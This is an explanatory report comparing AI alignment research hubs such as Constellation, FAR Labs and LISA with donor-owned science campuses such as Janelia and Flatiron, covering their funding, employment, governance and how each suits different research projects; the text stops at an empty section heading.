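# Shared-office AI alignment hubs and donor-owned research campuses compared

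## What the two kinds of research centre are

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems reliably do what their makers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, a wider field that also covers security, policy and forecasting. Much of this work happens outside universities and AI companies, in small nonprofits and among researchers who live on individual grants. In Berkeley and London, many of these people share offices set up for such work, including Constellation, FAR Labs and the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). Each is a hub, a shared research office that hosts people employed or funded by many separate organisations.

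At a donor-owned campus, by contrast, one philanthropic body owns the centre, pays for the research and employs the scientists. Biology and physics both have examples. The Janelia Research Campus in Virginia belongs to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American philanthropic body that funds biomedical research. The Flatiron Institute in New York is a division of the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and basic science.

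The two kinds of centre differ mainly in whether they employ their researchers. A hub provides desks, meals, meeting rooms and company to researchers who are employed or funded elsewhere, whereas a campus hires its own. The manager of a hub can therefore take away someone's desk but not their salary, and ordinarily has no authority over what they study. The director of a campus has a say in both salaries and research topics, and has to find the money for salaries every year.

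The two kinds of centre overlap in places, though people at FAR Labs and Flatiron would have little trouble saying which kind they work in. FAR.AI, the nonprofit that runs FAR Labs, employs its own researchers and also rents desks in the same space to other organisations' staff. At Flatiron, some centre directors are also university professors.

### The people and bodies involved

The host is the organisation that holds the lease or building and runs a hub. It deals with the landlord, orders the lunches and decides who gets a key. Constellation's published staff list, for example, has 33 people, none with the title of research scientist. They include an executive chef, an IT specialist, a finance lead and eight people in the team that runs research programmes.

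A resident organisation is an independent organisation whose staff work from a hub. It keeps its own budget and payroll and can leave. Apollo Research, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour, was an early resident at LISA. Some people at a hub don't belong to a resident organisation. When Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, the team behind LISA, publicly introduced the centre, they also listed independent researchers on grants and remote workers with ties to Oxford, Cambridge, the AI company Anthropic and several other institutions.

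Hubs also host fellows, who are on funded research placements that usually last three to six months. Constellation runs a Visiting Fellowship of that length for people who already do AI safety research full time, and a separate programme, Astra, that pairs newer researchers with senior advisers. Its staff also support the Anthropic Fellows Program and the OpenAI Fellowship. These are company fellowships, in which an AI company pays and mentors the fellows, though they may work from a hub. A nonprofit's employee, a fellow on a philanthropic stipend and a fellow paid by an AI company can therefore share a room at Constellation, even though Constellation employs none of them.

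The campuses use the word "fellow" differently. At Janelia, a fellow was a junior laboratory head rather than a visitor for a season. When the campus opened, ten group leaders and six fellows were moving in, and Yajnik reported in *HHMI Looking for Farm Hands* that all sixteen would head small laboratories with full HHMI funding. A group leader is a scientist whom a campus employs to run a research group with money from the campus's owner rather than outside grants. The hubs have no equivalent post. A senior researcher who leads a team at a hub does so within a resident organisation, using money that organisation has raised.

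Two administrative services fall between the two models because they let a hub do some of an employer's work without directing the research. One is fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and administers money for a project that has no legal body of its own. If three researchers win a grant before they have set up a company or charity, the sponsor receives the money, keeps the accounts, pays the bills and answers to the donor for how the project spent it. Fox and colleagues listed having to build a legal structure just to receive a grant among the distractions that slow promising researchers down, and they proposed sponsorship as the way to avoid it.

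Similarly, an employer of record legally employs and pays people whose work another organisation directs. LISA's founders listed both services as "upcoming" when they introduced the centre.

### Why anyone built them

The founders of the hubs tried to make a scattered field work better. Fox and colleagues argued that people who finish a good training programme in AI safety often cannot find a job, because the existing organisations have few openings. They thought that those who carry on alone are less productive and struggle to meet co-founders, early hires or critics. An ordinary rented office does not help much, since the neighbours cannot check an idea about a model's inner workings and may be people who should not overhear it. The founders proposed a building where people in the field could work alongside each other without sharing an employer. Their post was also an appeal for support,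 and its claims about productivity rest on the founders' experience rather than measurement.

For decades, HHMI had employed scientists at host institutions across the United States. In 1999, according to Janelia's own history, HHMI's leaders concluded that some problems needed people from different disciplines working in one place, that too few scientists were building new research tools, and that experienced scientists had too few places where they could still do experiments instead of managing them. Gerald Rubin, who planned the Janelia campus and became its first director, also objected to outside grants. He argued that committees of peers tend to be conservative and that a review every three to five years discourages risky projects. HHMI therefore announced that it would itself fund all research at the campus, "with no outside support".

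The Simons Foundation's *New Institute Pushes the Boundaries of Big Data* (2016) presented the Flatiron Institute as a place to develop methods and software for scientific data, because instruments and surveys were producing more than scientists' usual methods could handle. The foundation also called Flatiron the first centre of its kind to run wholly on private philanthropy.

The donors behind the campuses knew roughly what kind of science they wanted and created posts for it, while the hubs' founders mostly wanted to help other people's projects. This partly explains why the hubs own so little of the work done in them.

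### The hubs

Constellation began as a project of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does applied alignment research. It was running by November 2021, when *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021) described it as a shared office that Redwood hosted and operated. People from the Alignment Research Center, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Open Philanthropy often worked there. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in late 2025, is a main funder of the hubs. By June 2023, professionals from roughly 20 organisations were using the space, according to Open Philanthropy's grant record, *Constellation*.

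That same year Constellation became a separate legal entity. Redwood transferred about $4.3 million in assets to it, including grant money that Redwood had been holding for Constellation's use, and the new entity had 13 employees, according to the 2023 tax filing data in Cause IQ's *Constellation Research Center*. It is now called Constellation Institute and is a public charity under US tax law. Holdings' *Constellation Institute Inc*, a directory entry, dates its tax-exemption ruling to January 2024. The office is in downtown Berkeley. An early Constellation job notice, *Site Operations Lead*, described four floors hosting over 100 people a week. By 2026, *Senior Business Operations Generalist* put the weekly figure at over 250, although another notice on Constellation's website that year, *Talent Mobilization Program Lead*, put it at over 200. The lower figure may be older wording that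 nobody updated.

The Lightcone Offices, another Berkeley hub, ran from August 2021 until their host, Lightcone, closed them in March 2023. FAR.AI, AI Impacts and Encultured had their main offices there. Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 people used the space in all. It also published the running costs and its reasons for closing, which few hubs have done.

FAR.AI opened FAR Labs in downtown Berkeley in March 2023, the month the Lightcone Offices closed. FAR.AI is a US charity founded in July 2022 that does its own research and runs FAR Labs as one of its programmes. FAR Labs had about 30 members within roughly half a year, most of them from four anchor organisations, and FAR.AI then invited applications with the aim of reaching 40 to 50. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reports 40 members by December 2023. The users by then included FAR.AI, AI Impacts and MATS, a programme that trains new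 alignment researchers under mentors, so two of Lightcone's three main tenants were sharing an office again. *Head of Engineering Research*, a 2026 job notice from FAR.AI, still gives the membership as 40, although FAR.AI's own staff grew from 12 to more than 40 over the same period. Since FAR Labs reached its target range in its first year and stayed there, its small size looks more like a choice than a failure to attract people.

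LISA opened in September 2023 and is the only one of the three outside the United States. Its founders chose London because the large AI companies have offices there, the British government was taking an interest in AI safety, and many capable people could not or would not move to California. The company behind it dates from June 2023 and changed its name that October. The Charity Commission's *SAFE AI LONDON LTD* shows that it registered as a charity only on 14 January 2025, more than a year after LISA opened. Its registered address is 25 Holywell Row in Shoreditch, Hackney. Early residents included Apollo Research, Leap Labs and the course provider BlueDot Impact. A later LISA strategy document named five training programmes that also use the building: LASR, MATS, ARENA, PIBBSS and Pivotal. Their cohorts come and go, so the number of people in the building must vary a good deal over the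 year. Neither the founders' post nor the charity register contains a headcount.

### The campuses

HHMI broke ground on Janelia in Ashburn, Virginia, in 2003 and opened it in 2006. Rubin's team had studied the Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, England, and AT&T's Bell Labs, and it copied their shared features: small groups, leaders who still work at the bench, internal funding, strong support facilities and limited tenure. The planners chose the research subject only after construction had begun, when workshops in 2004 led them to focus on how circuits of nerve cells process information and on the imaging tools needed to study this. HHMI now gives each research area about 15 years, and it opened the first competition to choose a new one in October 2018. The campus has a research building 900 feet long, a guest house and a housing village, and HHMI added 144 apartments between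 2011 and 2015. No hub has comparable facilities. The most recent staff figure, 650, comes from wiki.ronlab.site's *Janelia Research Campus*, a copy of the Wikipedia article from late 2025, and deserves less weight than a figure from HHMI would.

The Flatiron Institute grew out of an in-house centre that the Simons Foundation, a private foundation Jim and Marilyn Simons established in 1994, set up in 2013 to build computational tools for biology. The centre's success led the foundation to extend the model to other sciences, and the institute began work in 2016. According to the Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute*, an account from its early days, the institute had 60 scientists, all working full time for the foundation. The foundation contrasted this with its grants programmes, which support researchers at universities. Flatiron is part of the foundation, which calls it "an internal research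 division". It occupies 162 Fifth Avenue in Manhattan, and its centres cover computational biology, astrophysics, quantum physics and neuroscience, among other fields. When the building was dedicated, the foundation expected it to house around 230 scientists and programmers at full capacity, according to the Simons Foundation's *Gov. Andrew Cuomo Joins Jim and Marilyn Simons to Dedicate Flatiron Institute* (2017).

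### The five centres side by side

The sizes in the last column of the table measure different things, so they don't rank the centres. Constellation counts the people who come in during a week, so someone who comes every Tuesday counts the same as someone who is there every day. FAR Labs counts members. Janelia counts staff, including the many non-scientists needed to run a campus with laboratories and housing. Flatiron counts only scientists and programmers.

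The money column also needs a caution, because the hubs draw on both grants and fees, in proportions that vary. Constellation took in just under $6 million in 2023. About $1.1 million of that was payment for services, and most of the rest was grants and donations. FAR Labs planned to cover its daily running costs from members' dues and to use grants for visitors, workshops and other programmes. LISA charges long-term residents according to their circumstances and also receives general support from Coefficient Giving, including the March 2025 grant described in Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*.

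| Centre | Owner or host | Who employs the researchers | Main source of money | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constellation | Constellation Institute | Resident organisations and other outside employers; fellows have stipends | Grants, notably from Coefficient Giving | 200 to 250 a week (2026) |
| FAR Labs | FAR.AI | Resident organisations, including FAR.AI itself | Members' dues for running costs, grants for programmes | 40 members (2026) |
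| LISA | Safe AI London Ltd, a charity | Resident organisations and outside institutions | Grants, notably from Coefficient Giving, and residents' fees | No headcount in its public records |
| Janelia | HHMI | HHMI | HHMI | 650 staff (2025) |
| Flatiron | Simons Foundation | Simons Foundation | Simons Foundation | 230 scientists and programmers (2017 plan) |

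## Deciding who employs the researchers and who sets their direction

A hub's host decides only whether researchers get desks. The researchers and their funders make the other decisions about a line of research, from how to get its first funding to when to stop it. At a campus, the institution makes most of these decisions.

### From idea to ending at a hub

Many projects at a hub begin before there is an organisation to run them, and Constellation runs programmes for people at that stage. Constellation's *Programs* lists an incubator that gives founders four months of funding and operational support, alongside the Astra and visiting fellowships. The Founders Residency is for teams that are further on. Its next round runs from 11 January to 2 July 2027 and takes three to six teams, with up to four people from each. Residents get desks, meals, help with hiring and regular meetings with a member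 of staff. They pay nothing and give up no equity, but Constellation doesn't fund them or provide fiscal sponsorship. It expects most accepted teams to have funding already and can introduce the others to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more.

A grantmaker, who may never have worked in the building, therefore makes the decision that matters most to such a project. A team that wins a grant hires whom it likes on its own terms. Around the fourth month, Constellation's staff meet with each founding team to review what has changed and what the organisation needs next, but nobody's salary depends on this review. Most teams then move to their own offices. Constellation reserves ongoing access for established people and organisations whose work fits its mission.

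A host could supervise more closely than this. When they introduced LISA, Fox and colleagues planned to check routinely whether LISA was still the best place to support each resident's work, and to shift support towards research areas that looked more valuable. They also planned year-long research fellowships, whose holders would meet LISA's research director every two weeks and report their progress every three months. This supervision would have been close to a manager's, but it would have applied only to LISA's own fellows. A resident organisation with its own grants could ignore the host's advice if it was willing to risk losing its desks.

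Projects at a hub mostly end because a grant runs out and isn't renewed, or because the people leave for other jobs. Fox and colleagues treat these departures as successes. They list residents hired by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the British government's AI Safety Institute, and they regard finding such jobs for residents as part of LISA's mission. But for a team of three, losing one member to Anthropic may end the project.

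### Appointment, money and review at a campus

HHMI's guiding principle, set out in its *Research Policies*, is to support "people, not projects", and its scientists have flexibility in how they conduct their research. At Janelia, a group leader whose first idea fails can try another without applying for new funding.

Janelia appoints group leaders for up to ten years, with a review at five. They do no teaching and little administration. Each has two paid scientists for the first five years and four after that. In a recent round of appointments in computation and theory, applications closed in November 2025 and finalists came for interviews in February 2026.

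The institution decides the broad subject that group leaders work within. Janelia offered about $250 million over 15 years, or roughly $17 million a year, in a call for proposals for a new research area. The winner becomes head of the area and recruits up to four other senior group leaders and eight to ten early-career ones. One competition, which opens with a two-page proposal, therefore determines what up to 15 research groups will work on. Janelia's *Overview* distinguishes these areas from two core areas that have no fixed end, one for developing molecular tools and imaging and the other for computation and theory.

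Janelia's *Grants, Fellowships, and Awards* policy, last updated in January 2025, bars researchers, including group leaders, from applying for or accepting grants from governments or other nonprofits, and HHMI does not take grants from companies. Researchers also may not be listed as unpaid collaborators on another institution's application to a government agency, though a group leader can write a letter promising unfunded help. In unusual circumstances, the campus itself may apply to another nonprofit for a grant of at least $1 million for a large team project or a shared facility. Departing researchers may apply through their next employer if the grant starts after they leave. Postdoctoral researchers can compete for certain outside fellowships and accept the honour, but the money comes from HHMI.

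Flatiron is less strict. According to Flatiron Institute's *Careers*, its researchers "do not need to write their own grants", but some also hold posts at nearby universities, where they may help write grants. The ranks resemble a university's. Flatiron Institute's *Research Scientist/Research Scientist* (2025), a notice for posts in computational mathematics, states that research scientists lead their own programmes, receive a research budget and help select and review staff. Senior research scientists oversee groups and report to their centre's director.

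The terms for more junior posts in the table below come from two other Flatiron Institute job notices, *Flatiron Research Fellow, Center for Computational Mathematics* and *Associate Research Scientist/Research Scientist (Open Rank), Initiative for Computational Catalysis*.

| Position | Length | Who pays | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders resident, Constellation | Six months | The team's own funders | Most teams leave for their own space |
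| Research fellow, Flatiron | Two years | Simons Foundation | A third year if performance is good |
| Associate research scientist, Flatiron | Three years | Simons Foundation | Up to three more years, or promotion |
| Research scientist, Flatiron | No fixed term | Simons Foundation | Continues in post |
| Group leader, Janelia | Up to ten years | HHMI | Review at five years |

Flatiron takes up a new subject when the foundation finds someone to lead it. According to the Simons Foundation's *The Flatiron Institute* (2020), Jim Simons built the institute in-house rather than at a university because he wanted to take part in the exchange of ideas, and he helped recruit the head of each centre. After that, by his own account, he let the leaders "carry the ball". The newest lines of work are a series of ten-year initiatives. The Simons Foundation's *Flatiron Institute Launches Initiative for Computational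 Catalysis* (2024) describes the first, which designs substances that speed up chemical reactions. It opened with eight people and will grow to around 25. Both scientists who lead it had worked in Flatiron's quantum physics centre.

### What one employer can coordinate

Janelia's planners wanted to take on some projects that no small group could. According to Janelia's *History*, in 2004, before the campus existed, they imagined "1,000 person-year" projects that would each occupy up to 100 people for up to ten years, and they thought Janelia could support two or three at a time.

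Such a project begins as a pilot in one group's laboratory or in a visiting scientist's work. If several groups are interested and the method looks feasible, the campus pays to turn it into a Small Project, which can run for up to three years and may then grow into a Large Project. Janelia's *Project Team Model* gives the example of MouseLight, which stayed small while its team improved the microscope and data handling, and expanded later. A steering committee sets each project's scientific direction. As Janelia's *Project Team Organization* explains, an executive committee reviews all the projects every quarter, and outside scientists review the large ones twice a year. Janelia's advisory board considers the outside scientists' comments and must approve the whole set of projects before HHMI's trustees can fund it.

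FlyEM, which maps the nervous system of the fruit fly, is the largest of these efforts with a full public record. It produces a connectome, a diagram of every nerve cell and the connections between them. The work began in 2008, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *The history of fruit fly connectomics at Janelia* (2026). Rubin estimated at the start that tracing the connections by hand would take 250 people two decades. The team had to make the process more than 100 times as efficient, and many neurobiologists doubted that the result would be worth having.

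HHMI described in 2020 how the campus did this. Harald Hess, a senior group leader, and his colleagues took microscopes that other engineers had designed to run for minutes or hours, and spent nearly ten years refining them to run for months or years without a gap in the images. Other staff wrote software to store the images and let outside scientists search them. The group of technicians who traced cells and corrected the computer's mistakes grew to nearly 50 people in four years. This work would be hard to staff from separate organisations, because the microscopes were of little use without people to correct the tracing, and those people had nothing to correct until the microscopes worked. A university would also give neither group much credit before the work was finished.

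In January 2020 the team published a map of 25,000 cells and expected to finish the entire nervous system by 2022. It took until October 2025, when Janelia announced a map of more than 166,000 cells in *Researchers reveal connectome of the male fruit fly central nervous system* (2025). The full account, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2026), followed the next September, with eight Janelia laboratories among the contributors. The reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, which took part. That is less than a hundredth of Rubin's 5,000, although the 44 years presumably leave out most of the work on microscopes and software. FlyEM also survived a three-year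 delay, during which a team on short grants would have had to go back to its funders at least once.

Researchers employed by Google supplied the algorithms that traced the cells, and Rubin thought these algorithms made the project more than ten times faster. Janelia's grants policy allows this kind of partnership as long as the company provides no funding. Janelia's *Steering Committee* lists scientists from the Zuckerman Institute and the Laboratory of Molecular Biology among the members of FlyEM's committee.

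People outside Janelia were also the first to map a whole adult fly brain. In 2024 researchers at Princeton and Cambridge published a map of a female's brain, which included about 140,000 cells but not the nerve cord. They worked from images that Davi Bock's laboratory had made while at Janelia, according to UKRI's *First map of every neuron in an adult fly brain*. It seems that a campus laboratory had to make the images, but a looser network could do much of the rest. Lou Scheffer of the FlyEM team goes further, saying in an announcement from Card, one of the outside members of FlyEM's committee, that there is "no conceivable way" for one organisation to map a mouse's brain, which is far larger.

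### Three people with an untested idea

Suppose three researchers think they can detect deception in an AI model from its internal activity but have not yet run an experiment. Janelia studies biology, so the comparison here uses a hypothetical alignment research campus that follows Janelia's rules.

At a hub, the three would start with Astra, where Constellation directs people who are still exploring. The Founders Residency is for people who have already tested their plan with others who know the area. Each would apply separately, and perhaps not all would get in. In its notice for Astra's strategy and governance stream, Constellation set a deadline of 3 May 2026 for a five-month fellowship starting in September, so the wait is about four months. If the first experiments went well, the incubator could pay for four more months. By the end of that period, the three would have had about nine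 months of income and could have learned whether the idea was any good.

In the second year they need a grant. If each earns $130,000, the bottom of Flatiron's range for an associate research scientist, their pay comes to $390,000 a year. A grant of $250,000 would last them less than eight months, even if they spent nothing on computing. The Founders Residency would give them free desks for half of that year while they looked for more funding. For the rest of the five years they would rent an office or apply to another hub. FAR Labs would be a reasonable choice, since FAR AI gives organisations priority over independent researchers there. Pay alone for years two to five would cost about $1.6 million, and a funder could end the project by not renewing a grant.

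The three friends could almost fit into one group at the imaginary campus, which pays for a new group leader and two scientists, but the campus appoints only the leader, so the other two would become that friend's employees. They would apply once, wait some months for an interview and then get either five years of pay or nothing. If chosen, they could work on something else if the idea failed in the first spring, or hire two more people after the fifth-year review if it succeeded. Flatiron's posts would suit them less well, because each friend would have to win a job separately and their contracts might end in different years.

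The campus commits about $1.95 million in pay before its main review, based on an application from people with no results. A cautious selection committee would probably reject them in favor of someone with a longer record. Funders at the hub can find out whether the idea works at all by spending a fraction of that amount, which is a considerable advantage for an untested idea. This advantage weakens once the idea has passed its first tests, when the team would rather do research than explain to a grantmaker why it needs another year.

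### A tool that needs thirty engineers

Suppose a software platform for inspecting the inner workings of many AI models needs thirty engineers to build and maintain it. Flatiron pays research scientists who specialise in software $155,000 to $215,000, so at those rates the engineers' salaries would total $4.7 million to $6.5 million a year. Over five years that is $23 million to $32 million, before computing, benefits or rent.

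A resident organisation is free to build this at a hub, but the hub would contribute little. A team in the Founders Residency can bring only four people, and thirty engineers would fill three-quarters of the places at FAR Labs. The organisation would have to raise the money first, and large grants tend to go to organisations that already have a record. FAR.AI's own growth shows how long this can take. *What's New at FAR.AI* reported five technical staff at the end of 2023. FAR.AI wanted to add up to five more within a year but thought it could afford one or two. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reported 15 researchers and enough money to pass 30 over the following year, when FAR.AI would be about four and a half years old. The $30 million came from at least five funders and was also meant to cover events, fellowships and a new governance team.

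Ten resident organisations with three engineers each could try to divide the platform between them and settle technical disagreements over lunch. But nobody could move an engineer from one part to another, and if the organisation building the data format lost its grant, the other nine would have to wait or replace it. That makes this a poor way to build one tool whose parts all have to be ready together, though it might work for separate tools that share a standard.

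A campus on Janelia's model would also need more than a year to hire thirty people. It would spend perhaps a year as a pilot with two or three scientists, then up to three more years as a Small Project, so it might not reach full size until the fifth year, no sooner than FAR.AI did. A campus could grow faster by starting as Flatiron's catalysis initiative did, with eight people and a ten-year plan, though even that stops growing at about 25. Once the engineers are at a campus, they gain security because their employer has already decided where the money will come from. The director can also assign people to dull but necessary jobs such as documentation and testing.

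They would also have to persuade their colleagues. If the campus can support only two or three projects of this size, putting thirty engineers on one platform means another proposal has to wait. At a hub, nobody makes that choice for the whole building, though funders may make a similar one without telling anyone.

### Independent bets and common effort

Fox and colleagues give the main reason for preferring many small employers, which is that nobody can yet say which research agendas will succeed, and the most useful ones may not exist yet. They call AI safety pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no framework that most researchers accept. They argue that LISA should therefore support a wide range of agendas to "decorrelate failure". They expect some of the work to fail and take that as a sign that they are diversifying enough.

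The correlation matters because it changes the chance that at least one agenda succeeds. If ten agendas each have a one in ten chance of success and are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If all ten rest on the same assumption, so that they succeed or fail together, the chance is only 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, but LISA's case depends on its agendas being closer to independent than to fully correlated.

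Having ten employers in a hub does not guarantee ten independent research directions, because people there hear the same talks, often come out of the same training programmes and may depend on the same grantmaker. Fox and colleagues saw this danger and promised to guard against groupthink. Still, a founder who wants variety should look at where residents' ideas and money come from, since the number of organisations in the building is a poor guide to it.

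A single employer can also pursue varied research. Janelia runs small projects beside large ones, and FAR.AI set out in 2023 to pursue several directions at once because it thought other AI safety laboratories each focused on one. But the same few managers choose all the projects, so any blind spot they share will affect every one. A donor who needs no one else's approval can, however, back work that most of the field thinks foolish, which is how FlyEM began. A campus may therefore have less variety than a hub and still add work to the field that committees of peers would have refused.

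The argument for coordination is strongest where work has little value until it reaches a certain size. A third of a fly's brain was useful to some neuroscientists, but a hundred separate groups tracing a few cells each could not have followed a signal from the eye to the leg. It is less clear how much alignment research is like this. Early ideas about how to oversee a model often need only a few people and some computing power, while building a platform that many laboratories will rely on for years seems closer to FlyEM's work.

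At a hub, researchers can pursue a question that the host thinks hopeless. The Simons Foundation argues that its own scientists have a more useful freedom, because they don't chase grants and can take on risky work that needs years. Leslie Greengard, who ran its first in-house centre, says the academic system of credit doesn't suit the people or the timescales that scientific software needs. At universities, graduate students often write the software and then leave, with nobody left who can maintain it. Olga Troyanskaya, a Flatiron group leader, built a large public repository of genetic data there that she had wanted to build since becoming a professor. These accounts come from the foundation's own anniversary book, so they are hardly neutral, but a small team at a hub would face the same problem of abandoned software if its grant ended.

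Scientists at Janelia don't have to raise funds, but a group leader whose proposal the campus rejects cannot take it to another foundation and stay in post. A team at a hub can apply to another grantmaker after a rejection, though there may be few others. A campus can best protect its scientists by giving them long terms and letting them change direction within those terms, as Janelia does with its group leaders. Its project teams have less freedom, since several committees review them and the trustees decide their funding.

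Hubs can bring researchers in faster than campuses, but this advantage is easy to exaggerate. Teams that applied to the Founders Residency by 15 November could be at their desks by 11 January, while Janelia took about three months to get from its deadline to interviews. Yet a donor can move faster than either when it wants someone. *"You Get Ideas." Inside a Top Science Foundation's Most Ambitious Project Yet*, in Inside Philanthropy, reports that Greengard gave a presentation to the foundation and a few days later had an offer to start a centre. A campus is hard to enter mainly because it has so few posts. A ten-year appointment fills a place that a hub could have given to twenty successive six-month residents, most of whom would have learned something there, though few could have finished a large project.

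### Organisations that do both

FAR.AI combines the two structures, since it directs its own researchers but not the other organisations at FAR Labs. *What's New at FAR.AI* described the work it wanted as too large for individual academics or independent researchers and of little interest to companies. Its current self-description, *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit*, adds grants to outside researchers. FAR.AI tries ideas with its own staff, uses events and grants to build a wider field around them, and then scales up the best results.

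This gives researchers an option between the hub and the campus. A 2026 FAR.AI job notice on Jobera offers $170,000 to $270,000 for a research lead who will develop an agenda and build a team to carry it out. One of the three people in the earlier example could take that job and skip the months of setting up an organisation, but would have to answer to FAR.AI's managers. Unlike a campus, FAR.AI has to raise its own money, so its staff's jobs depend on its next round of grants. It says that having several funders helps it survive changes in any one of them. FAR.AI's growth may also concern the hub's residents, because its new researchers could want the desks that other organisations now use.

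The Astera Institute, a philanthropic organisation in Emeryville, a few miles from the Berkeley hubs, has become more like a campus over the past year. It had already funded outsiders through a residency for open science projects. In December 2025 it announced an in-house neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, with more than $600 million over ten years (Astera, 2025). Then, in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) committed over $1 billion over the coming decade to a division that works on artificial general intelligence, or AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. The two sums may overlap. The division will look for brain-based designs and aims to make the resulting systems safe and aligned.

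Astera's residency continues, and *Residency Program* invited applications for a group starting in August 2026, with full funding for 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as a typical hub fellowship. But the in-house programmes now affect who gets in. Astera's co-founders, McCaleb and Chou, wrote in an update on the institute's new structure that they were refocusing the residency on people and ideas in areas where Astera has a long-term commitment and its own expertise. An applicant in one of those areas will find colleagues who understand the work. Someone who thinks that brain-inspired AI is the wrong path to safety has less reason to apply and would probably do better at a hub.

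## Setting up the board and the rules of admission

A researcher whose ideas don't interest a donor may do better at a hub, but only if the hub's staff offer them a desk. The staff answer to a chief executive, who answers to a board, and residents ordinarily have no vote on the board's members. At a campus, the people at the top also control salaries and research budgets, so a bad decision there does more damage.

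### How Constellation separated from Redwood

Until 2023 Constellation had no board of its own. When Open Philanthropy recommended a $3 million grant for the office in June of that year, Redwood's directors still made the final decision on who could use the building. A group that disagreed with Redwood about research, or wanted to hire one of its engineers, also needed Redwood's permission to work there.

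The separation took more than a year. Redwood transferred most of the money in 2023, but its 2024 tax filing, reproduced by the nonprofit data site Siviq, shows a further grant of $250,000 and about $430,000 in improvements to the leased office. The person who kept Redwood's books that year had the same suite and telephone numbers that Cause IQ lists for Constellation.

Redwood was a resident organisation at Constellation and had once owned it. The two also shared leaders. Nate Thomas co-founded Redwood and ran it for two years. According to Redwood Research's 2024 staff biography, *Nate Thomas*, he then chaired Redwood's board while serving as Constellation's chief executive. James Bregan, Redwood's secretary and treasurer, was on Constellation's payroll.

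Redwood's board had three voting members at the end of 2024: Thomas, Ammon Bartram and Redwood's chief executive. The filing lists two of them as independent, who must be Thomas and Bartram because the chief executive drew a salary from Redwood. In an American tax filing, a director's independence depends mainly on whether the director takes pay from the charity or does business with it. Someone who runs the building where the charity's staff work can still pass that test, so a funder who wants an independent board has to ask about ties other than pay.

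Constellation now describes its research centre as a project of Constellation Institute, an independent nonprofit. Cause IQ still labels it a subordinate of Redwood, but that entry is based on the 2023 filing and the label is probably out of date. The Org, a site that publishes organisation charts, lists Nate Thomas as a former chief executive who remains an adviser.

Nicole Ross was Constellation's interim chief executive in early December 2026. She had led its convening team, which runs events and brings people in the field together. That team now also has an interim director. Ross had earlier worked at Coefficient Giving, the charity evaluator GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, to which many people in AI safety belong. An organisation that makes a long-term agreement with an interim chief executive may have to discuss it again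 with a permanent one.

Constellation's board members are harder to identify. The staff page names no directors, and Lucido Data's *CONSTELLATION RESEARCH CENTER INC*, drawn from the tax filings for 2023 and 2024, names five people for each year without their titles. American charities list directors in the same part of the filing as officers and the best-paid employees. Thomas, Bregan and Alexander Beck received pay in 2024, but Tyler Storlie and Eli Rose did not, so those two are the most likely outside directors.

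According to Coefficient Giving's profile *Eli Rose*, Rose is a programme director there who oversees grants meant to bring more people and organisations into work on global catastrophic risks. If this is the same Eli Rose, as seems likely, an employee of Constellation's main funder has probably had a vote on Constellation's board. Neither filing shows who the directors were at the end of 2026, so a resident who wanted to go over the chief executive's head that December would first have had to find out who was on the board.

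### LISA's trustees and FAR.AI's programme

LISA began with an advisory board of leaders from its resident organisations. Such a board can warn the host that an applicant would make a bad neighbour or that higher fees would make people leave, but the host can ignore it. A registered charity's trustees, by contrast, have authority over the charity, and in Britain they are legally responsible for controlling its work and management.

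The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* lists six trustees. The chair is Charles Ciumei KC, a senior barrister. The others are Connor Campbell, who joined in March 2026, David Norman, Andrew Sutton, Ryan Kidd of MATS and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI. MATS has run part of its training programme from LISA's office, so Kidd helps to govern a building that his own organisation has used.

Kidd can tell the other trustees what a visiting cohort needs, and Gleave brings useful experience from an organisation that runs its own hub. But a trustee has to act in the charity's interest, and Kidd's two roles would conflict if LISA were deciding what to charge MATS or which training programme should get the last free room. He would need to leave that decision to the others. MATS and Gleave's organisation have also shared FAR Labs in Berkeley. A founder who wants trustees with experience of running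 or using a hub will have trouble finding any without such ties, so it makes sense to appoint enough other trustees to decide without them, and LISA has four.

The chief executive reports to these trustees. When LISA advertised the job, apparently in early 2025, it had five full-time staff. The job included responsibility for raising money and coordinating admissions. This combination is normal in a small charity, but it gives the person choosing between applicants a reason to favour an organisation that can pay for twenty desks. LISA also wanted someone with experience of keeping a "non-partisan space" where people with different evidence-based views could work.

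FAR Labs has no separate board, because it is one of FAR.AI's programmes. Like Constellation's residents before 2023, its members are hosted by a research organisation. This means FAR.AI doesn't need a second set of accounts or directors, and its own researchers are also affected by problems in the office, such as an internet failure. But a member that competes with FAR.AI for staff or grants can appeal no higher than FAR.AI's own board, whose first concern will be FAR.AI.

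### Who can overrule whom

HHMI's trustees and the Simons Foundation's board have much wider powers than a hub's board. HHMI's trustees must approve funding for Janelia's team projects, and Flatiron's centre directors work under the same board that oversees the foundation's grants to universities. A campus's board can stop a line of research it dislikes, whereas researchers who are refused a desk at a hub can carry on elsewhere.

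Campus boards are also less exposed to outside opinion. If a hub's residents all complained, the hub would soon hear from its grantmakers and lose fees as people left. A foundation with its own endowment has no such check. That freedom helped the fruit-fly map, but it could also let a hopeless project continue for years.

| Centre | Who runs it | Who can overrule them | What they control |
|---|---|---|---|
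| Constellation | Interim chief executive (December 2026) | Board of Constellation Institute | Access and the host's programmes |
| FAR Labs | FAR.AI's managers | Board of FAR.AI | Access, and FAR.AI's own research |
| LISA | Chief executive | Six trustees | Access and the host's programmes |
| Janelia | Campus director | HHMI's leadership and trustees | Access, salaries and research money |
| Flatiron | Centre directors | Simons Foundation's leadership and board | Access, salaries and research money |

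### When researchers and managers disagree

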